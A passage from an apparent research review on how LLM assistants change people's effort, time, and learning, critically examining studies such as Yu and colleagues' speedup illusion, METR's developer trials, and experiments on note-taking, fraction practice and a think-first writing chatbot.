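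| White and colleagues | Gemini or no assistant, 20 people | No significant change | Slower reactions with AI |
| *Asking Questions the Right Way* | Two ways of prompting an LLM, 4 people | Lower for all four with the new tool | Lower theta/alpha ratio for three |

Burelli and colleagues had 60 computing students in Italy and Denmark write two Java programs, one with ChatGPT and one without, in varied order and with up to 20 minutes for each. In the first task, students using ChatGPT had a lower ratio of theta to alpha brain waves (p = .04), which suggests less mental work. This difference did not appear in the second task (p = .79), but students using ChatGPT blinked more. The researchers interpret this as a sign of lighter load too, because people tend to blink less when reading hard material.

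The evidence is weak because the researchers tested ten measures and corrected for multiple tests only within each type of signal. The overall difference in the EEG ratio had a p-value of about .0055, so a simple correction for all ten would raise it to about .055. AI use and task order together explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratio.

The researchers had planned to compare workload ratings with both performance and body signals, but compared them only with performance. Students who reported high effort tended to write worse programs, with or without ChatGPT. But in tests of sustained attention that Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe, people who reported more effort did better. A high effort rating can come from someone who is struggling or someone who is trying hard and succeeding.

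White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured how much attention people had to spare. Twenty computing students read six pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini chatbot and three without, then answered four questions about each without AI. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button each time. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare.

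Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with Gemini, so a response that normally took 500 milliseconds would have taken about 556. They were 12.7% slower while reading the code and 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. But their Raw TLX scores (p = .180) and difficulty ratings (p = .161) did not change significantly. Their average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without.

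Typing can't explain the result, because the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. The students had to divide their attention between the code and a chat window on a second screen, and some also compared Gemini's explanation with their own. White and colleagues think students who used Gemini built a weaker understanding of the code, which made the questions take more effort to answer. The code stayed visible during the questions, so some students may have been reading parts of it closely for the first time.

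The title overstates the results, since the students did not report that the work felt significantly easier. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times but only about 120 workload scores, one per student per task, each covering both reading and answering questions. With so few scores, a modest change in perceived workload could have gone undetected. The statistical model accounts for some students being slower than others but not for Gemini slowing some students more than others, so the reaction-time result is probably less certain than its p-value (below .001) suggests.

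Students also had to spend at least two and a half minutes on even the shortest code, so they couldn't save effort by reading Gemini's summary and moving on, one of the main ways an assistant could help. The experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot alongside code takes up attention, but it doesn't show that people work harder overall when they can finish early.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested software that interviews people about what they need and then writes a prompt for them. All four participants reported less workload with it, and their average score fell from 39.6 to 21.7. The theta/alpha ratio fell for three of them but rose from 1.55 to 2.14 for the fourth, who was working on quantum computing and knew little about it. The researchers suggest that the interview questions made this person think more.

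Everyone used an ordinary chatbot on the first day and repeated the same task with the new software on the second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The EEG ratio also fell most while people were waiting for replies (29%), when a reduction matters little, and least while they were checking the results (7%). Physical demand had the highest average rating on the first day, at 57.5 out of 100, which is odd for typing and may partly reflect the discomfort of wearing an EEG cap.

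### What a mismatch can mean

When people report less effort with an assistant but a brain or body measure stays flat, the measure may be too insensitive. Researchers could check this by having the same people do an easy and a hard version of the task without an assistant. If the measure changes between those versions, a flat result with the assistant is more informative, but otherwise researchers can't use it to tell whether the assistant saved effort. White and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, since their students read short, medium and long code both with and without Gemini. But without Gemini, students responded fastest on the medium-length code, so their reaction times did not simply rise with length.

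People may also give lower effort ratings because the work was pleasant or turned out well. Someone who just submitted a polished page may remember the task as easy, even if they thought hard for most of it. Asking for a quick effort rating before and after the result appears would show how much success affected the answer.

Both measures may also be right, because the effort may have changed in kind and not in amount. One student in the code experiment "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code", while others checked Gemini's explanation against their own reading. Averaging ratings or brain activity can hide such differences. To detect them, researchers would have to label each minute of a session as prompting, waiting, reading, checking or writing, and compare ratings and signals within each activity.

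## Expected and actual savings when people hand a task to AI

In a large experiment on short, simple tasks, people expected an LLM assistant to save them almost a minute per task, but it saved only a few seconds. It made the tasks feel easier, though by less than they expected.

### Choosing by expected cost

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* examines what makes people offload mental work. According to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, which lists their main points, the choice depends on how much thinking a task would otherwise require and on how people judge their own abilities. People can misjudge their abilities and so choose poorly when to offload.

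In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) express this account as a comparison in which people should hand over a task when doing it alone would take more effort than using the tool. In practice, people can only compare the effort they expect. Someone splitting a restaurant bill may overestimate how tiresome the arithmetic will be, or forget that they would have to type all the amounts into a chatbot. Either mistake makes the chatbot look like a better choice than it is.

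### Predicted and actual savings on 24 simple tasks

Yu and colleagues looked for both mistakes in three preregistered studies, whose plans they recorded in advance. The studies had 2,691 participants in total, counting 307 people twice because they took part in two samples.

The researchers wrote 24 tasks, an easy and a harder version of each of 12 types. For example, the easy addition task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. In another type, people had to name either one Olympic medallist or five. Every task took less than five minutes without help. The assistant was GPT-4o, in a chat box on the same page as the task.

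To compare expected with actual savings, the researchers had 600 people read tasks and predict how much time and effort each would take. Another 1,001 people did four tasks each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with the chatbot. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one prompt. The researchers measured effort on a scale from 1 to 7 by averaging answers to five NASA-TLX questions, leaving out the one on physical demand.

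| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues define a "speedup illusion" as expecting AI to save more time than it does:

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

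99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 seconds, which is more than 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5 seconds

Their "offloading illusion" is the same inequality for effort:

predicted effort alone − predicted effort with AI > actual effort alone − actual effort with AI

2.66 − 1.76 = 0.90 points, which is more than 2.36 − 1.74 = 0.62 points

Both gaps were statistically significant, but they have different causes. Each can be split into the error about working alone and the error about working with AI:

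time: (99.0 − 93.7) + (86.2 − 43.3) = 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2 seconds

effort: (2.66 − 2.36) + (1.74 − 1.76) = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 points

People predicted fairly well how long the task would take without AI, but their estimates of the time with AI were half the actual time. (One line of the paper reverses the comparison between estimated and actual time with AI, but the averages are clear.) They predicted the effort of using AI correctly on average, but overestimated how hard the task would be without it.

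The average effort predicted for tasks with AI was accurate, but it included errors that cancelled out. People found the tasks slightly more mentally demanding with AI than predicted, by 0.18 points. But they felt more successful and less insecure or annoyed than predicted, by about 0.2 points each, which brought the average back down.

The actual time saving was not statistically significant (p = .07), but the effort saving was (p < .001), at about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Ratings of mental demand and of how hard people had worked fell the most, by about 16 points each.

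The same team had found a similar pattern among 1,237 people. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI lowered effort by 0.61 points but saved no time overall. They suggest that people may think a task is quick because it feels easy. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (.26), so neither predicts the other well. But the experiment did not test whether confusing the two causes the speedup illusion.

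In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, some people predicted how long the tasks would take with help from a highly intelligent person instead of AI, and they expected to save only about 11 seconds. Yu and colleagues conclude that the illusion is specific to AI. The comparison shows that people don't expect every kind of help to be fast, but nobody in the experiment worked with a human helper, so the predictions about human help could have been just as wrong.

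### Where the time went

People using AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting and 37.6 seconds reading the reply and finishing their answer. Prompting alone took longer than people had predicted the whole task would take with AI. Waiting took only about three seconds in the companion experiment.

On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 with AI, a loss of 10 seconds. AI significantly sped up six of the 24 tasks and slowed five, including these:

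| Task | Seconds saved with AI |
|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence review of a water bottle | 89 |
| Rewrite a longer text more clearly | 81 |
| Give five other words for "enjoy" | 57 |
| Summarise 200 words in a sentence | 37 |
| Add seven numbers | 31 |
| Summarise 50 words in a sentence | 23 |
| Justify a decision in a long moral dilemma | −22 |
| Name one Olympic medallist | −31 |
| Name the colour made by mixing white and black | −35 |
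| Name the colour made by mixing six others | −41 |

AI saved time mostly when people would otherwise have had to write or read a lot, and wasted time when the answer was a word or two. The savings on rewriting may be somewhat inflated because the researchers disabled copying and pasting for people working alone.

Chatbot users who pasted in the instructions took 66.2 seconds on average, compared with 102.0 for those who wrote their own prompts. Handing over the whole task may therefore be faster than working alone, but people chose whether to paste, and those who did may have been quicker workers anyway. Even the people who pasted took about 50% longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted.

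Reading the reply can also take up the time saved. In the companion experiment, people had to construct a logical argument with the same form as an example about rain and rainbows. They predicted that AI would save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two. GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow, and one person asked it to use simpler terms.

### How often people chose AI

In another of the three studies, 498 people each did four tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it for 47% of tasks, whereas 33% of the prediction sample's answers had favoured AI.

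| | Said they would prefer AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |

Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of people used it for this. About 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but their predicted and actual figures measure slightly different things. The predictions come from people who said how they would prefer to do a task. The actual figures count anyone who sent even one prompt, including people who had already worked out the answer and were only curious or wanted to check it. The chat box was also directly below the space for the answer, so people might have used it more than they prefer to simply because it was in front of them. Different people supplied the two sets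 of figures, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged their own habits.

A positive attitude to AI predicted how often people used it, but liking to think did not. People who disliked thinking did, however, expect larger time savings from AI.

### Why people who chose AI reported more effort

The effort ratings seem inconsistent. When researchers randomly assigned people to use AI, reported effort fell from 2.36 to 1.74. But when people chose whether to use AI, they reported slightly but significantly more effort on tasks they did with it (2.11) than on those they did alone (1.99, p < .01).

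The likely explanation is that people chose AI for harder tasks, as the SAP developers may have done. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI always lowers a person's effort rating by 0.6 points. They do an easy sum alone and rate it 1.8. They would rate a hard sum 2.8 without AI, but they use AI and rate it 2.2. The hard sum still gets the higher rating, even though AI reduced the effort it took.

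People used AI more often on the harder versions, which made up about 60% of the tasks done with AI and 41% of those done alone. That difference alone is too small to hide a saving of 0.62 points, so people probably also chose AI for tasks they personally found difficult. One participant said they used it for a sum because "I'm not great at math". In the third study, too, people who found the tasks more difficult were more likely to use AI.

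A rough calculation supports this explanation. If AI saved its usual 0.62 points, people would have rated the tasks they chose it for at 2.11 + 0.62 = 2.73 without it. Combining those tasks with the 53% that people did alone gives an average unaided rating of

(0.47 × 2.73) + (0.53 × 1.99) = 2.34

This is almost exactly the 2.36 reported by people the researchers assigned to work alone. If AI had saved no effort when people chose it, the overall average in the study where people could choose should have been close to 2.36, but it was about 2.05. The calculation compares separate groups, so it is only approximate.

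How people used AI may also have contributed. In the Olympic task, one person asked the AI whether Simone Biles was a medallist. They had already thought of an answer, so using the AI added the work of checking it.

Yu and colleagues say people often choose AI when it doesn't save them meaningful time or effort. The evidence is reasonable for time on the easy tasks, but much weaker for effort. In the randomised comparison, which is the better test of how AI affects effort, AI significantly reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks.

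### Does using AI correct people's expectations?

In the third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. People who had worked alone did not use AI less than those who had filled in the questionnaire.

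People who had started with AI were also less convinced that doing the easy tasks alone was faster, by 0.34 points on a 7-point scale. Their beliefs about effort did not change significantly. Yet people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer per task than those who worked alone. Because people chose which tasks to do with AI, this comparison has the same problem as the effort ratings.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate its speed, which leads them to use it more. Random assignment provides convincing evidence that using AI for two tasks increased its use on the next two, but the role of beliefs about speed is less certain. The researchers asked about speed after people had chosen whether to use AI, so some may have been justifying their choices. Others may have continued out of habit, as one participant who explained, "I was already using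 the chatbot," seems to have done.

The study also measured only the next few minutes, and people might learn more from longer work. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), researchers who designed studies with AI rated it as more helpful afterwards, but they revised their views downward most on how much effort and time it saved. Participants in the third study received no feedback on their times, so they had little chance to notice that AI was slower.

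### Limits of the simple tasks

The tasks were so short that typing a prompt could take longer than answering. Prompting takes up a smaller share of the time in longer work. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three design tasks, with or without an AI tool. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers. All four researchers worked for Figma, which makes the tool.

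Savings over a whole working week are smaller, because AI helps with only some of the work. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%. About half reported almost no saving, a few reported savings of more than 20%, and some said their work took longer.

The chat interface also contributes to the 10-second loss on easy tasks, because people have to type a request. The loss need not apply to assistants built into other software, such as a spellchecker that underlines mistakes as someone types. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. A newer one might write clearer replies, but it would not shorten the time people spend typing a request.

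Yu and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and did not vary what people stood to gain from a good answer. Someone writing a real thank-you message might spend longer checking an AI draft, or might prefer to write their own.

Because people were required to use AI, the average saving of 7.5 seconds includes those who would never have chosen it to add two numbers. People who choose AI for the tasks they find hardest might save more.

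### METR's trials with software developers

An earlier trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap between expected and actual savings in longer, skilled work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Most tasks took up to a couple of hours, and the researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each one.

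The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 76 |
| Believed afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could tell which tasks would take longest, since their predicted times correlated with their actual times both with AI (.64) and without it (.59). Like the people doing simple tasks, they mainly misjudged how AI would change those times.

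The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. Its size was also uncertain because the study had so few developers (95% interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% and new recruits' time by 4%, but both intervals included zero.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment left out many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by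 early 2026.

More recent models have increased the possible savings. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two models, so it does not show how long the work would take without AI.

People's own estimates remain hard to trust. In a METR (2026) survey conducted between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a chart display in an hour when it would have taken a day by hand. If they would not have built it without AI, they have spent an extra hour working, not saved seven.

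### Can saving effort be worth losing time?

Taking longer with an assistant need not be a mistake. People may be willing to spend a little extra time to avoid mental effort, much as someone might wait for a lift rather than climb the stairs. The full cost of a task is then

cost = (value of a minute × minutes) + (value of a unit of effort × effort)

On the easy tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI. Using it was still worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 10 seconds to avoid the thinking. *The efficiency-gain illusion* calls using AI inefficient, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' own argument in their companion paper that time alone does not capture what people gain from AI.

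Overestimating a saving doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If someone expects AI to save 0.90 points of effort and it saves 0.62, they may still be glad they used it. The error matters when it changes the decision, for example when someone uses AI to save time on an easy task but takes longer.

When Yu and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not used AI, saving time was a common reason in both groups. People who chose AI because they thought it was faster did not knowingly accept a delay in return for less effort. This is the main weakness in the argument that people are sensibly trading time for ease.

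The developers' behaviour is similarly ambiguous. After METR's first trial, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor it had provided. Becker and colleagues think the developers must have been getting something of value from it. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference, and the trial did not measure workload. The developers also believed that AI made them faster, so their continued use of Cursor does not show that they would have accepted being slower. During the trial, METR paid them by the hour, so they lost little by taking longer.

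Asking people what they would pay to keep AI tools might separate how much they value ease from mistaken beliefs about speed, but only if they knew how long their tasks actually took. The typical respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, the answers varied enormously, and the researchers used an AI model to estimate salaries.

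AI can also be worth using because it improves the answer. In the simple tasks, the researchers discarded 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% of answers from people using AI because they were wrong or poor. Removing these answers made the times easier to compare but left out a benefit that could justify an extra 10 seconds. The calculation also leaves out any skill people would have kept or gained by doing the task themselves, which matters more for a pupil learning to add than for an adult checking a bill.

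## What reduced effort does to learning and unaided performance

A pupil who practises fractions with an LLM assistant may put in less effort but later struggle to add fractions alone. This depends largely on which part of the work the assistant does. In one school experiment, pupils reported slightly less effort when they studied with a chatbot than when they took notes, and they remembered less three days later. In other experiments, people who reported less effort did just as well or better when they worked without the assistant.

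### Which effort builds memory

People remember material better when they have thought about what it means. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, explain this with the levels-of-processing framework, a 1970s theory of memory. Someone who links a new fact to other facts, or draws a conclusion from it, has more ways to recall it later than someone who only reads it.

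People create such links when they retrieve an answer from memory, organise material or explain it. Taking notes, for example, makes readers pick out what matters and put it in their own words. Psychologists call these tasks "desirable difficulties" because they make studying harder but help people remember.

Other effort teaches little. A student can spend an exhausting hour correcting the commas in a bibliography or searching a badly organised website for a definition, and know no more about the subject. This is extraneous load, and it is worth keeping only if the lesson is about bibliographies or searching.

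The same fall in workload can therefore help or harm learning. Suppose two pupils each write a page about the Cuban Missile Crisis, and an assistant lowers each pupil's Raw TLX score from 50 to 35. One has the assistant lay out the page and format the references, and uses the time saved to work out why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. The other has it explain the causes and spends the time on the layout. The first pupil should do better on a history test the following week, although their workload scores are identical.

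### Scores with the assistant and scores without it

To find out whether an assistant affects learning, researchers have to test people after taking it away. Two comparisons are then possible:

aided gain = practice score with AI − practice score without AI

learning gain = later unaided score after practice with AI − later unaided score after practice without AI

An AI assistant can greatly improve students' performance while they use it, yet have no effect on their learning or even harm it. Yan and colleagues illustrate the difference between performance and learning with a student who crams the night before a test, does well and soon forgets the material. They also criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies on how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. It found a large improvement (g = 0.7), but in "academic performance", which probably reflects how well students did while using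 the tool. In another study they describe, undergraduates gave their classmates better feedback with an AI assistant's help, but the improvement shrank when they no longer had the assistant.

Yan and colleagues recommend retention tests, which measure what people remember after a delay, and transfer tests, which measure whether they can apply a skill to new problems.

### Notes and a chatbot in seven English schools

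Kreijkes and colleagues tested how much pupils aged 14 and 15 retained from two history passages, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis. They recruited 405 pupils from seven schools in England and analysed data from 344. Each passage was just under 400 words, and pupils studied each for 10 to 15 minutes. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to take notes with or without the chatbot. They also randomised the order of the passages and activities.

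Three days later, the pupils took a test they hadn't been told about. It included questions about facts stated in the passages (retention), questions that required connecting ideas (comprehension), and one that asked them to write down everything they remembered (free recall). The table shows how much higher pupils scored with each kind of note-taking than with the chatbot alone. The effect size, d, is the difference divided by how much that difference varied between pupils.

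| | Notes alone | Notes and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (out of 20) | +1.92 (d = 0.44) | +0.57 (d = 0.13) |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | +0.95 (d = 0.38) | +0.35 (d = 0.14) |
| Free recall (out of 50) | +1.02 (d = 0.21) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Effort rating (1 to 5) | +0.25 (d = 0.26) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Difficulty rating (1 to 5) | +0.51 (d = 0.52) | +0.41 (d = 0.40) |

Notes alone raised retention from roughly 44% to 54%. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less, and both of its gains were only just significant (p = .040 and .048).

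Copying may be one reason. About a quarter of the pupils who had both tools produced notes in which more than 70% of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's replies. For about one in six, the figure was over 90%. These pupils had done little of the selecting and rephrasing that makes note-taking useful. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils question the chatbot first and then write their notes without it, or that the software block pasting.

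Extra study time doesn't explain the results. Pupils spent 0.8 minutes longer on a passage when they took notes than when they used the chatbot alone, and 1.5 minutes longer when they did both, yet taking notes alone helped more than doing both. Study time also did not predict test scores.

The difference in effort of 0.25 was small, equivalent to about 6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. That is less than many of the savings people have reported for writing or clinical notes. A researcher who saw only the effort ratings might have concluded that the two ways of studying were nearly the same.

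The pupils learned less with the chatbot than with notes, but on average they thought they had done equally well with both. They rated the chatbot 0.41 points more helpful than notes and 0.68 points more enjoyable. According to the paper's abstract, most pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking, but in the paper's table 42% preferred the chatbot, 27% preferred notes, and the rest were undecided or indifferent. Among pupils who tried the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred the combination and 16% preferred the chatbot alone.

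The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it shows that taking notes worked better than using the chatbot, but not whether using the chatbot was better or worse than reading alone. Pupils were also more used to taking notes. About half did so often or always when reading for school, while only about 15% used an LLM that often.

The test may also have missed some of what the chatbot taught. Nine in ten pupils asked the chatbot for background or a fuller explanation at least once. One asked for Nelson Mandela's life story, and another asked why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passages, so knowing the answers to such questions earned no marks.

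### Practising fractions in five groups

*Designing Against Deskilling* looked for a similar loss in arithmetic. The study randomly assigned 704 British adults to one of five groups in August 2026. Everyone practised ten fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each one. They then rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 and took a six-question test, without AI, that used the same operations on new numbers.

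One group practised without AI, and a second had an assistant that gave guidance by default but supplied the full answer if asked. The other three groups had the same assistant. After each problem, the third group received feedback that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, without telling them to change. The fourth group had a reward scheme. A correct answer earned 10 points, but only 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth money. The fifth group had both the feedback and the reward scheme.

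| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Practice score | Effort during practice (1 to 9) | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 7.63 | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 7.55 | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 79% | 7.24 | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 74% | 7.84 | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 78% | 7.51 | 64% |

With the assistant alone, the aided gain was about 9 percentage points and the learning gain was about −3 points. The learning result was not significant (p = .244; 95% interval from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5), so the experiment found no clear harm but could have missed a moderate one.

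Reported effort was almost the same in the first two groups. They differed by 0.08 points (p = .992), or 1 point on a 0-to-100 scale, with an interval from about −5 to 7.

An obvious explanation is that many people hardly used the assistant. About 31% of the AI-only group never used it, and 61% never asked it for a full answer. The question was also about how much mental effort the problems "required", a word that is as ambiguous here as in the NASA-TLX.

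Other experiments have found clearer harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes one by Bastani and others, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. In most of those practice conversations, students asked for a solution. Liu and others also found worse unaided performance, and 61% of their participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Having to ask explicitly for the full answer may have been enough of an obstacle to protect people in the fractions experiment.

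In that experiment, people who requested more answers did worse on the test. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of problems for which someone requested the answer was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. The researchers adjusted for how confident people felt beforehand, but confidence is an imperfect measure of skill. Someone who is bad at fractions has more reason to ask for answers and would probably have scored lower anyway.

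The evidence on feedback is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50% (p = .030, one-sided). The two groups with feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher than the two AI groups without it, though the interval around that difference just included zero. Feedback mainly seems to have reduced repeated requests. After requesting one answer, people without feedback requested the next one 70% of the time, while those with feedback did so 56% of the time.

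The effort ratings for feedback and reward suggest that more effort does not always mean more learning. People who received only feedback reported the least effort of any group and had the highest test score, while those who received only the reward reported the most effort and had the lowest score. The difference in effort between these two groups was significant (p = .010). The reward discouraged people from using the assistant at all, perhaps even for hints that would have helped them learn the method, so they may have spent their extra effort being stuck.

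Even with feedback, people who had practised with AI scored about the same as those who had practised without it. Feedback may have prevented a loss, but the experiment does not show that people learned more with the assistant than they would have through ordinary practice.

### Learning less and losing a skill

"Deskilling" can mean that people fail to build a skill because an assistant did their practice for them, or that they lose a skill they already had. The fractions experiment gives more evidence about the first problem. Most of its participants had presumably learned fractions at school, but its single session was too short for a skill to fade from lack of use.

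*Designing Against Deskilling* cites an example of the second problem, in which experienced endoscopists found fewer adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancer) when they worked without AI after months of working with it. Their software marked suspicious areas on video, so the finding does not transfer directly to LLM assistants. A closer test would take doctors who have used an AI scribe for a year, switch it off for a week, and compare their notes with those of colleagues who never had one.

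### Preparing for a philosophy discussion

Effort fell more, apparently without harm, in Bounajim's North Carolina State University dissertation, *Is AI the End of Critical Thinking?* Bounajim asked 168 undergraduates to read "Moral Luck", an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and prepare for a class discussion. Some had only the essay, some also had a ready-made analysis of it by GPT-4, and some had a chatbot. The chatbot group received the analysis too, after they had finished preparing.

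| Average | Essay only | Essay and AI analysis | Essay and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic load (0 to 10) | 5.85 | 5.45 | 4.67 |
| Extraneous load (0 to 10) | 5.36 | 4.71 | 3.84 |
| Germane load (0 to 10) | 6.06 | 6.42 | 6.39 |
| Multiple-choice test (out of 15) | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Discussion questions (out of 9) | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.56 | 4.86 |

Students with the chatbot reported significantly less intrinsic and extraneous load than students who only read the essay, by 12 and 15 points respectively on a 0-to-100 scale. Germane load, the kind that goes into learning, did not differ. At first glance, a teacher would want this combination of results.

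The case is weaker than it looks because students rated their own engagement and learning on the germane load questions. Pupils in the school experiment were poor judges of how much the chatbot had taught them, and these undergraduates may have been no better. The chatbot group felt more confident than the essay-only group but did not know significantly more about the essay.

The AI analysis improved students' answers to the discussion questions (p = .019). One question asked them to invent a situation that illustrated a type of moral luck, and the analysis had just defined each type and given an example. Students answered minutes after preparing, so the result shows that a clear summary helps people take part in a discussion the same day, but not whether they would remember the summary at the end of term.

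Bounajim also read all the requests students had sent. Of 57 students, 28 only asked the chatbot to explain or summarise, and 21 asked more pointed questions. The other eight offered their own interpretation, for example by asking whether the child in one scenario could share the blame for running into the road. Bounajim concludes that how students used the chatbot mattered more than whether they had it. That is plausible, but students chose how to use it and only eight offered interpretations, so the study can't separate the effect of asking good questions from the effect of being the kind of student who asks them.

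### Thinking before the AI will write

If assistants spare people effort they should be making, designers can try to restore it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that would not write text for people until they had done some thinking. The 398 participants each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four studies.

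One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group started with a chatbot that tutored them, and could switch to one that wrote text for them only after their draft contained a position and an argument for it. A fourth group had the same two modes, but each person could switch at the time someone in the third group had become able to, regardless of what they had written themselves.

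Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same studies. Half of the passages contained a mistake. Participants could look at the summaries but could not use AI for this task.

| Average | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by time | Unlocked by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Essay length in words | 277 | 308 | 286 | 299 |
| Parts of an argument in the essay | 8.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
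| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |

People who had to think first reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 versus 4.47 on a 7-point scale, p < .001), a difference of about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration did not differ significantly across the four groups, so the extra effort apparently did not annoy people.

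The extra effort had little visible effect on the essays. Their length did not differ significantly, and they had almost the same number of claims, pieces of evidence and similar parts as essays written with the ordinary chatbot, though fewer counterclaims. These counts don't measure how persuasive the essays were. The clearest difference was that people copied much less of their essays from the AI.

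Accuracy in judging the passages also did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. When people who had to think first spotted a mistake, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot group. But they did not correctly diagnose significantly more of the flawed passages overall (44% against 38%).

However, they were nearly five minutes faster. Su and colleagues suggest that these people had already built an understanding of the topic, while users of the ordinary chatbot had put that work off. This explanation does not easily account for the group without AI, whose members had done all of their own thinking about the essay and still took 21 minutes to judge the passages.

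The chatbot's tutoring mode may explain more of the benefit than the lock does. Among people who unlocked the writing mode by thinking, fewer than half sent it a request, and 81% of the group's prompts went to the tutor. The comparison with the ordinary chatbot therefore tests the lock and the tutor together. The group that unlocked the mode by time should help separate their effects, but the researchers recruited it later, and the mode did not unlock for 34 of its 94 members before they finished, in some cases because of a software fault.

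The task without AI also came straight after the essay and tested a different skill. To find out whether thinking first makes people better writers, researchers would have to have them write another essay without AI some weeks later.

### Questioning the AI's plan

In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the added effort came later, when 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed, some did both, and some did neither.

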